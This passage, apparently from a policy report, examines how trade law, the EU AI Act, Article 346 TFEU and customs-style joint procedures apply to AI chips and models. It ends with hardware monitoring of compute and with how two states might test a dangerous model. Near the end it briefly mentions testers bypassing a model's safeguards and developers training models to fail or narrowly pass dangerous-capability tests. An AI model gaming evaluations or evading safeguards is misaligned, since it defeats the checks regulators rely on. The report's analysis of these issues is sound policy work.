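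Its most promising claim would come from Article VI of GATS, the only part of that agreement that China relies on in DS615. A member must administer general measures reasonably and impartially in sectors it has opened to trade. It must also offer suppliers a prompt review of decisions that affect trade in services. The letter went to a single company, so it may not count as a general measure. The duty to offer review is more promising, because American courts will examine so little of an export control decision.

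If a panel reached the security exception, the military clause in GATS would fit a Norwegian hospital even less well than the GATT's fits the carmaker. The United States would have to argue that anonymous accounts let foreign armies use the model and that Anthropic couldn't detect them. To use the emergency clause, it would have to point to a crisis with another country, since it has none with Norway. A panel would also have come too late, because Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days and consultations alone can take 60 days.

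The November control on data centres also concerns remote use, but BIS wrote it as a licence requirement for chips, which helps the agency show its authority under American law. But chips are goods, so the same drafting brings the control under Article XI. If BIS had the power to regulate the renting itself and used it, a complainant would have to rely on the weaker rules of GATS.

WTO members have never settled whether a product that arrives only as data is a good or a service, so it is unclear which of the two treaties covers model weights sent abroad over a network.

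### What a winning state would get

A panel recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the treaty, normally within about 15 months. It can't cancel an American regulation or order BIS to issue a licence. The United States could comply by narrowing the licence requirement, for instance to buyers with military links, while leaving the H200 in 3A090.a, because Article XI limits how a government restricts exports, not how it classifies them.

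The carmaker would get nothing for the years it went without its server. Only states can bring a case, and the WTO doesn't award damages for past losses. If the losing state doesn't comply, the winner can negotiate compensation or ask permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs worth as much as the trade it is losing. This can take a long time. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025), the EU was seeking permission to retaliate over American duties on Spanish olives almost seven years after it complained about them.

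None of this is available while an appeal is pending before the empty Appellate Body. A state can still act without permission, and the EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate if an opponent blocks a ruling with such an appeal. After the metals rulings, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would do something similar.

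China responded to US chip controls without waiting for a ruling. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2025, it suspended some of its mineral controls as part of a deal in which the United States paused a rule of its own.

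## Does an export classification exempt AI from European AI law?

An export classification does not exempt an AI system from the EU's AI Act. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and whether a system qualifies depends on who receives it and how they use it, not on any control list. A dual-use listing is mild evidence against the exemption, because dual-use items by definition also have civilian uses.

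The Act doesn't cover chips, because it regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system has to work out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which an H200 server with no software on it doesn't do. The Act does use computing power to classify general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the former American entry for model weights.

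### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or public bodies market, put into service or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The words "in so far" mean that the Act can apply to a system for one use but not for another.

An earlier draft, proposed by the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council, would have excluded systems "developed or used exclusively" for military or national security purposes, according to the civil society group ECNL (2022). The final text doesn't mention development, so a system from a defence laboratory is not permanently exempt.

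*Recital 24* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act explains why the Act excludes military and national security uses of AI. The legislators considered public international law the better framework for lethal force and other military uses, and the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) adopt the Court of Justice's definition of national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts don't qualify. The AI Act covers ordinary police work and the activities of EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

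The Act's exclusions for research mention "AI systems or AI models", but Article 2(3) mentions only systems. A laboratory that sold a general-purpose model only to defence ministries might therefore still have the duties that the Act places on model developers. It could reply that Article 2(3) also bars the Act from affecting member states' national security powers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 2(3) unchanged.

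### A listed model, an army customer and a civilian buyer

Suppose the EU added model weights to its dual-use list, and a general-purpose model from a Paris developer matched the new entry. The developer would need a licence to send the weights to Brazil, but its duties under the AI Act would stay the same, because it sells the model to banks and hospitals.

The developer couldn't escape the Act by writing "for defence use only" in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover a similar case, in which a company's terms rule out high-risk uses but its marketing promotes them. The Commission considers the statement alone insufficient and expects all the company's materials to be consistent with it. The draft concerns the Act's high-risk category, not Article 2(3), but an authority would probably treat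 a false claim of military purpose the same way.

As with export classification, the company makes the first assessment. National market surveillance authorities supervise it, and a company in doubt can ask them or the Commission's AI Act service desk. Their answers resemble informal advice from BIS more than an official classification.

If the developer also supplies the same model to an army, the military use is outside the Act, whether or not anyone modifies the model first, but the developer must still comply for the product it sells to everyone else. In the Commission's example, a company that offers one facial recognition system for both law enforcement and national security must meet the Act's requirements. A separate version sold only to the army would be outside the Act, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) doubts that building two versions would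 be profitable.

The Act probably applies even to an army if it uses the model to rank applicants for a civilian job in a barracks kitchen, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, and recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The army could argue that feeding soldiers is a defence purpose, and the recital doesn't settle how far that argument goes.

In the third case, a rescue service wants to search for flood survivors with a military image-recognition system built to find tanks in drone footage. The Act applies to the rescue work even if the army only lends the system for a week. Under the recital, the rescue service must make sure beforehand that the system complies. If the manufacturer itself markets a rescue version, it has to comply as the provider. That could be difficult, because the manufacturer never had to write the Act's technical documentation for the military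 version, and some of the information may be secret.

The Act's requirements then depend on the civilian use. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. It also lets each party choose whether to apply the convention to national security activities, but any activities a party leaves out must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions.

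The convention therefore does not cover targeting systems in any country, but it could cover an intelligence agency's program for analysing intercepted calls in some countries and not in others. Verfassungsblog considers the national security clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. It adds that EU member states remain bound by that treaty whatever the AI convention covers.

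The AI convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027.

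When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act, so a company exempt from the Act under Article 2(3) would probably have few new duties under the convention in the EU. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's own principles to private companies.

### Article 346 and the Finnish turntable

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a member state depart from EU law to protect its essential security interests in connection with arms, munitions and war material. States use it mostly to buy military equipment without inviting competing bids. It doesn't determine whether the AI Act applies, but it is relevant because the Court of Justice has had to decide, in cases under it, when a product with civilian uses counts as military.

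Like the GATT's security exception, Article 346 refers to measures that a state "considers necessary". According to *Why the EU Internal Market is Not the Correct Legal Basis* (Meershoek, 2022), member states generally assumed until 1999 that the article exempted all military procurement. That year the Court ruled against Spain, which had exempted imports of military equipment from value added tax and argued that its forces' effectiveness depended on the exemption. The Court's adviser noted that almost all of the tax would have gone back into Spain's own budget. The Court held that the article covers only "exceptional and clearly defined cases".

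Italy lost two cases in 2008 over helicopters it had bought, or allowed its authorities to buy, without competition. It had argued that the helicopters were dual-use items. The passages collected in Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *ECT-296* show that this argument hurt Italy's case. The helicopters were certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military use, and Article 346 protects competition in products "not intended for specifically military purposes".

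In the CJEU's *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012), case C-615/10, the military purpose was much clearer. The Finnish Defence Forces' research centre had bought a tiltable turntable, which holds and turns an object during electromagnetic measurements. Teare, Nelson and Campos (2012), in *European Court of Justice Mandates Broader Use of Competitive Tendering*, explain that the centre wanted it for simulated combat. But civilian engineers could use such a turntable in much the same way, and the centre hadn't followed the EU's bidding procedures.

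The Court held that the army's intention was not enough. Finland could rely on the article only if it met these conditions:

- The army intended the turntable for specifically military purposes.
- The turntable's own characteristics reflected those purposes, because someone had specially designed, developed or substantially modified it for them.
- Finland needed the exemption to protect an essential security interest, and a competitive procedure could not have met that need.

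The Court left the Finnish courts to decide whether this turntable had the necessary military design. Article 346 also requires the product to be on an arms list that the EU's member states agreed in 1958, but being on that list is not enough by itself.

### Would a chip or a model pass the InsTiimi test?

An H200 server would almost certainly fail the design condition, even if an army used it only for targeting, because the army gets the same server as a university. The Californian start-up's accelerator has a better chance of meeting the condition if the company redesigns it for a missile's guidance computer, for example to survive radiation and violent acceleration. Relabelling the accelerator and putting it in a sturdier case would hardly count as a substantial modification.

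Models are more difficult. A navy might take a published model and train it further on secret sonar recordings until it can identify submarines. The extra training might take only 1 per cent of the computing power that went into the original, but it would give the model a military ability that it didn't have before. The Court's test is about the product's characteristics, so the new ability should count for more than the amount of extra training. By contrast, an instruction to answer in naval jargon would leave the model itself unchanged. A court would also have to find an entry in the 1958 list that covers a set of weights.

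The AI Act's exclusion has no such design test, so the two rules can give different answers about the same product:

| Product and buyer | Does the AI Act apply? | Can the state avoid competitive bidding under Article 346? |
|---|---|---|
| H200 server for an army | No, it isn't an AI system by itself | Almost certainly not |
| General chatbot sold to banks and an army | Yes for the developer; no for the army's military use | Probably not |
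| Sonar model made for a navy and sold only to it | Probably not | Possibly, if it is on the 1958 list and bidding would endanger security |
| The same sonar model sold to a fishing company | Yes | The question doesn't arise, because no state is buying |

An export ruling could help a government meet the design condition if it classifies the item as "specially designed" for military use. Lists of military goods often include such entries, and an official applying one examines many of the same facts as a court applying InsTiimi. The court could treat the ruling as evidence but would not be bound by it. A dual-use classification would help the government less, as Italy's experience with the helicopters suggests.

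### Who should judge the purpose?

Governments have a good claim to decide what their security requires. They know the threats, which differ from country to country. Proving that an intelligence agency uses a system only for security might also mean revealing what the system can do. Meershoek adds that military procurement has a much stronger link to security than Spain's tax exemption had, and that open competition can destroy arms industries a state may need in a war. He therefore expects courts to scrutinise military purchases less closely.

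Belgium's highest administrative court took a similar view of a 20-year partnership worth about €1.46 billion. The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch objected that the deal served industrial interests and included activities that weren't strictly military. Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU* reports that the court left the government broad room to decide.

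One argument for review is that governments may abuse the AI Act's national security exclusion. Civil society groups fear they will use it for border management and other work that isn't national security, and Verfassungsblog cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent. The Court of Justice has rejected vague security claims before. Italy once required foreigners, but not Italians, to get permission to buy property in areas of military importance. The Court held that merely citing national defence couldn't justify this, and that Italy had to show real, specific and serious risks.

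The wording of the AI Act also favours review. Article 2(3) has no phrase like "considers necessary", and an authority can check whether the "exclusively" condition is met. Private companies can also claim the exclusion, and they have no special right to judge their own exemption. Secrecy makes checking harder but not impossible. Heuninckx (2014) notes that the treaties provide a special procedure for disputes under Article 346, in which the Court sits in private. That procedure doesn't extend to ordinary disputes about the AI Act.

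Verfassungsblog goes further and argues that the exclusion conflicts with the Court's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court held that EU law applies when a state makes private companies help protect national security. Article 2(3), by contrast, can exempt contractors. This argument seems too strong, because the ruling concerned duties on telecoms companies that existing EU privacy law already covered, and it doesn't clearly stop legislators from leaving contractors out of a new law. But contractors exempt from the AI Act may still have to obey other EU laws, such as data protection law.

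In many cases an authority could respect the government's judgment and still check the facts. To find out whether the sonar model has only a naval customer, it needs sales contracts and user records, not the navy's assessment of enemy submarines. A border surveillance system is harder to classify, because the government and the authority may agree on every fact but disagree about whether its purpose is national security or ordinary public security. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A developer can't apply that test when it puts the system on the market, because the threat may appear or fade years later.

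## Could a joint procedure settle a disputed classification?

States already use a joint procedure to classify goods for customs duties. A committee of the World Customs Organization can recommend whether customs officers should treat a smart watch as a watch or as a communication device. A similar procedure could settle most disputes about how fast an AI chip is, but governments would have to agree on a test for danger before it could settle whether a model is too dangerous to export.

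### How customs authorities settle a disputed code

Customs officers classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list with six-digit codes. More than 200 economies and customs unions base their tariffs on it, and the code usually determines the duty. An AI server, for example, would probably fall under heading 84.71, which covers computers. The WCO's *HS Convention* requires each party to use all the headings and bars it from changing their scope.

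Authorities still disagree about individual products. The WCO's *HS Dispute Settlement* attributes this partly to national court precedents and earlier decisions, which lead countries to assign different codes to similar goods. If two governments can't settle a disagreement by negotiation, they refer it to the Harmonized System Committee, where each party to the convention has one vote, except that the EU and its members share one. The Committee relies only on the Harmonized System's own wording and rules. It made 40 classification decisions at its September 2025 session, according to the WCO's *Harmonized System Committee Concludes its 76th Session with Remarkable Outcomes* (2025).

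Any party can send a decision back to the Committee or refer it to the WCO's governing Council. The deadline is the end of the second month after the session, so a decision from a March session becomes final at the end of May if nobody objects. After two re-examinations, nobody can ask for another. A single country can therefore delay a decision but, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block it permanently.

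The procedure's weakness is that the Committee settles disputes by recommendation, which binds the two governments only if they agreed to that in advance. Since 2001 the WCO has asked members to report within twelve months if they can't apply a decision, and it publishes the refusals, according to the WCO's *Application of Harmonized System Committee decisions*. In the late 1990s the Committee discussed making its decisions binding, but according to WCO records it first wanted to know how often countries failed to apply them. The convention still lets the parties choose whether to be bound.

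EU law gives the Committee's decisions more force. An importer can ask one national customs authority for a ruling called Binding Tariff Information. The European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)* explains that the ruling generally binds the importer and every customs authority in the Union for three years. The authority can revoke it early if the WCO or the EU's Court of Justice interprets the code differently. The Council of the European Union acknowledged in *Council Decision (EU) 2020/1707* (2020) that the Committee's decisions could decisively influence EU law.

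A Munich company can rely on a German tariff ruling when its server passes through Rotterdam, but Dutch customs might not accept a German finding that the same server needs no export licence.

Even this system doesn't guarantee uniform answers. Hoekman and Mavroidis, in *Nothing dramatic regarding administration of customs laws*, discuss a WTO dispute over blackout curtain lining, which German customs classified differently from customs authorities in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The Commission also gives national authorities guidance on preventing "BTI shopping", in which traders look for the authority most likely to give them a favourable code.

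### EC – Computer Equipment and EC – IT Products

In the mid-1990s, the United States complained that European customs authorities were charging too much duty on equipment for local area networks, which connect the computers in a building. The authorities had begun to treat this equipment as telecommunications apparatus, although Britain and Ireland had generally treated it as computer equipment until then. A WTO panel ruled for the United States because American exporters had "legitimate expectations" that the earlier treatment would continue.

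The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in May 1998. It held that a tariff commitment depends on what both sides intended, not on what one of them expected. It was also "puzzled" that the panel had not considered the Harmonized System. It said the panel should also have examined the WCO committee's April 1997 decisions, which classified some network equipment with computers.

The Appellate Body didn't decide which heading was right. Both governments agreed that the case was only about whether Europe charged more duty than it had promised. The United States therefore lost, even though the WCO's committee had supported its classification of some of the products. WTO members adopted the ruling on 22 June 1998 (Raghavan, 1998, *DSB Adopts Appellate Body Report on US-EC LAN Tariffs*).

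In the second case, the EU had charged duties of up to 14 per cent on flat-panel monitors, set-top boxes with a communication function, and printers that could also scan, copy or fax. The United States, Japan and Taiwan argued that a 1996 agreement made these products duty-free. Conconi and Howse (2012) report in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* that the EU said new functions had turned them into consumer goods. A monitor that can show films, for instance, resembles a television. The EU also argued that members would have to review the agreement's product list before it could cover such goods.

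The panel ruled against the EU in August 2010. It found that the agreement's general terms could cover products that had changed since 1996. The EU didn't appeal, and the European Commission's *WT/DS377* gives 30 June 2011 as the deadline for compliance. The ruling was binding, unlike a recommendation from the WCO's committee.

The dispute took three years from the first request for consultations to that deadline. The speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips more than quadruples in that time at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. A joint procedure for AI chips would have to work much faster, or it would mostly settle disputes about obsolete products.

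### Why tariff disputes are easier to settle

In a tariff case, the importing state has usually promised to cap its duty on a product. Once a tribunal knows which cap applies, it can check whether the duty exceeds it. States have rarely made comparable promises to license AI chips, so France could accept a joint finding about a chip's speed and still refuse the licence because it distrusts the buyer.

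Mistakes in export control can also be harder to reverse than mistakes in customs. A government can refund an importer who paid too much duty, but it probably can't get a chip back from a foreign military. Officials therefore have reason to restrict a doubtful export while the dispute continues, and not to let foreign experts lift the restriction.

The evidence is also harder to share. Anyone can buy a monitor and examine its sockets, but the case against a buyer of chips may depend on an intercepted message. In addition, some governments insist that only they can judge their security interests.

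Joint review is still possible when strong national interests are at stake. According to Conconi and Howse, the EU insisted on keeping many consumer electronics out of the 1996 agreement to protect Dutch and French television makers. It still accepted the ruling on monitors. Governments may likewise accept outside review of a chip's measurements, as long as the reviewers can't order them to approve a sale.

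### Three possible procedures

A joint procedure could rely on a joint laboratory, shared rulings or an international inspectorate, among other forms. The first two are illustrations adapted from customs practice and from the way EU members consult each other about export licences. The inspectorate is based on published proposals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would monitor national rules on the largest AI training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments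 be able to stop any training run that exceeds a set number of computing operations. The plan combines export controls with a global chip register and limits built into the hardware.

| | Joint laboratory | Shared rulings | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Chips bought from ordinary dealers, plus design data and firmware | The exporter's application and the first authority's calculations | Chip registers, electricity data, usage records and site visits |
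| Secrets | Experts see designs on the manufacturer's premises and publish only the results | Officials read the file in confidence; no intelligence is needed | Inspectors check hardware and, where possible, avoid seeing code, data or weights |
| Decision rule | Majority of three experts, one from each state and one chosen jointly | The ruling stands unless the other state objects within 30 days | A treaty would have to set one, such as a majority of member governments |
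| Legal effect | Both states accept the measurements but apply their own entries | Both states honour an accepted ruling for three years | Belfield's version would cut non-compliant states off from advanced chips |
| Likely reason to refuse | Foreign experts would see valuable chip designs | Foreign officials would interpret the state's own control list | Foreign inspectors would enter sensitive data centres |

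The joint laboratory requires the least from governments. Those with different thresholds could still use it, because the experts would report a chip's TPP and silicon area instead of deciding whether the chip was listed.

Shared rulings would save exporters more work, but the two authorities would have to trust each other and answer quickly. BIS is already late with American classification requests, so it could hardly check another country's rulings in 30 days without more staff. If it missed the deadline, it would have to honour a ruling it had never examined.

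An inspectorate has a much larger purpose than settling classification disputes. Belfield thinks it could work partly because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the main nuclear dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. States would join to keep their access to chips. That incentive also depends on there being few suppliers, and it would be weak for a state that could make good enough chips at home. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

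### What inspectors can and can't verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The methods that already work depend mostly on ordinary records and cooperation. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is most of what BIS needs to apply its data-centre control. Electricity use can reveal a large computing facility, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

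Software can identify AI training more precisely from patterns in power, memory and network use. In one set of tests, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work.

Checking a chip's location is fairly close to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from Shanghai to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrived sooner, the chip was not in Shanghai, provided nobody had copied its secret key to another device. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy.

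Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could help Malaysia and the United States trace smuggled servers, but it wouldn't show who was renting them.

Proving what a chip has calculated is much harder. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. Ansari reports an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Researchers have also proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. These methods are not yet secure or efficient enough for the largest models.

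The state under inspection may also own the chips and have laboratories that can alter them. Ansari argues that inspectors don't need tamper-proof hardware. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a government. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

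Remote controls would face a political objection even if they were better engineered. If a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, whoever issues the licence has power over every country that uses the chip. One proposal Ansari describes would require all or most of a group of governments to approve a shutdown. That would keep the United States from switching off foreign chips on its own, but it might also let a few members protect an ally that cheats.

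### Two states measure the same chip

Suppose France and Poland both apply an entry with a TPP threshold of 6,000, like the one in the EU's 2025 list. A chip can do 102,400 multiply-accumulate operations in each clock cycle at 16 bits. French officials use its maximum clock speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second:

TPP = 2 × (102,400 × 1.9 billion ÷ 1 trillion) × 16 = 6,226

They conclude that the chip is listed. Polish officials run a demanding program on it, measure a TPP of 5,300 and conclude that the chip isn't listed.

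A joint laboratory could quickly resolve part of this dispute. The entry uses the theoretical peak, which real programs seldom reach. The Polish measurement may be accurate, but it doesn't measure that peak, so the experts would discard it and check the number of multiplying circuits and the clock speed.

Now suppose the experts find that the manufacturer's firmware limits the chip to 1.8 billion cycles a second. At that speed its TPP is 5,898, just below the threshold. They could test whether a buyer can remove the limit. If changing a simple setting removes it, France has a strong argument for using the higher figure. If only the manufacturer can unlock the chip, the two governments have to decide what "theoretical peak" means for a chip with a software lock, which more measurements wouldn't settle.

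Under shared rulings, France would object to the Polish ruling within 30 days, and exchanging calculations would probably expose the mistake about the test program. If the governments still disagreed about the firmware, each would follow its own view unless the EU's Court of Justice settled the question.

An inspectorate would add little to the classification, since the experts can buy the chip from a dealer. It would be more useful after the sale, when inspectors could visit data centres and check whether the owners had unlocked their chips.

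### Two states disagree about a dangerous model

Suppose a developer in Paris sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers. The United States thinks the model could help criminals break into hospital networks and wants France to restrict foreign access, but France thinks the safeguards are good enough.

Each government has test results. American testers bypassed the safeguards, and the model broke into a simulated network in seven of ten attempts. French testers left the safeguards in place, and it succeeded in one of ten. Both results may be correct, because the Americans tested what the model can do and the French tested what it does for an ordinary customer.

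A joint laboratory could repeat both tests under the same conditions. It would need many more attempts, because seven successes in ten could reflect a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. With 70 successes in 100, the range would narrow to about 60 to 79 per cent.

The laboratory would also need more sensitive evidence to classify a model than a chip. The developer would have to let foreign experts use the model without its safeguards, and the United States would have to reveal its trick. If American officials had learned it from an informant, they might prefer to let the dispute continue. The experts would probably have to keep the test secret too, because developers could train models to fail it and criminals could learn from it.

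The table separates the questions in the two disputes that measurement can answer from those it can't.

| Question | Can a joint team measure it? |
|---|---|
| How many operations can the chip do per second? | Yes |
| Can a buyer remove the firmware limit? | Partly; a failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody can |
| Does a locked chip's higher speed count? | No, this is a question of interpretation |
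| How often does the model pass a given attack test? | Yes, with enough attempts |
| How many operations went into training the model? | Only by relying on the developer's records, for now |
| Will criminals find a way around the safeguards? | Partly; testers can find weaknesses but can't prove there are none |
| How much risk justifies a restriction? | No, this is a political decision |

Even if France accepted every American measurement, it could reasonably refuse the restriction because it might think hospitals gain more from using the model to find their own weaknesses than criminals gain from attacking them. Shared rulings wouldn't help, because neither country's list has an entry for models, so France would have to accept an American judgment about risk instead of a classification. A consultation period could still give foreign customers time to find another supplier, although the United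 States might consider 30 days too long if criminals already knew the technique.

An inspectorate could confirm where the weights were and who had access to the servers. But it could decide whether France had to restrict the model only if both countries had already accepted a rule for doing so. They might agree, for example, to restrict any closed model that succeeds in more than half of 100 attempts without its safeguards. The French model would exceed that limit, and the dispute would become much more like the chip dispute.

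Such a rule would have the same weakness as a chip threshold, because developers could adjust their models to score just below the limit. It would also miss dangers nobody had thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for stopping development and prefer a limit on training operations. They would use broader tests of ability to lower that limit as training methods improve. This limit gives inspectors a number to check, but Ansari cites research showing that models far below such limits can pose serious risks. France and the United States could therefore agree that the Paris model was below the limit and still disagree about whether it was safe.
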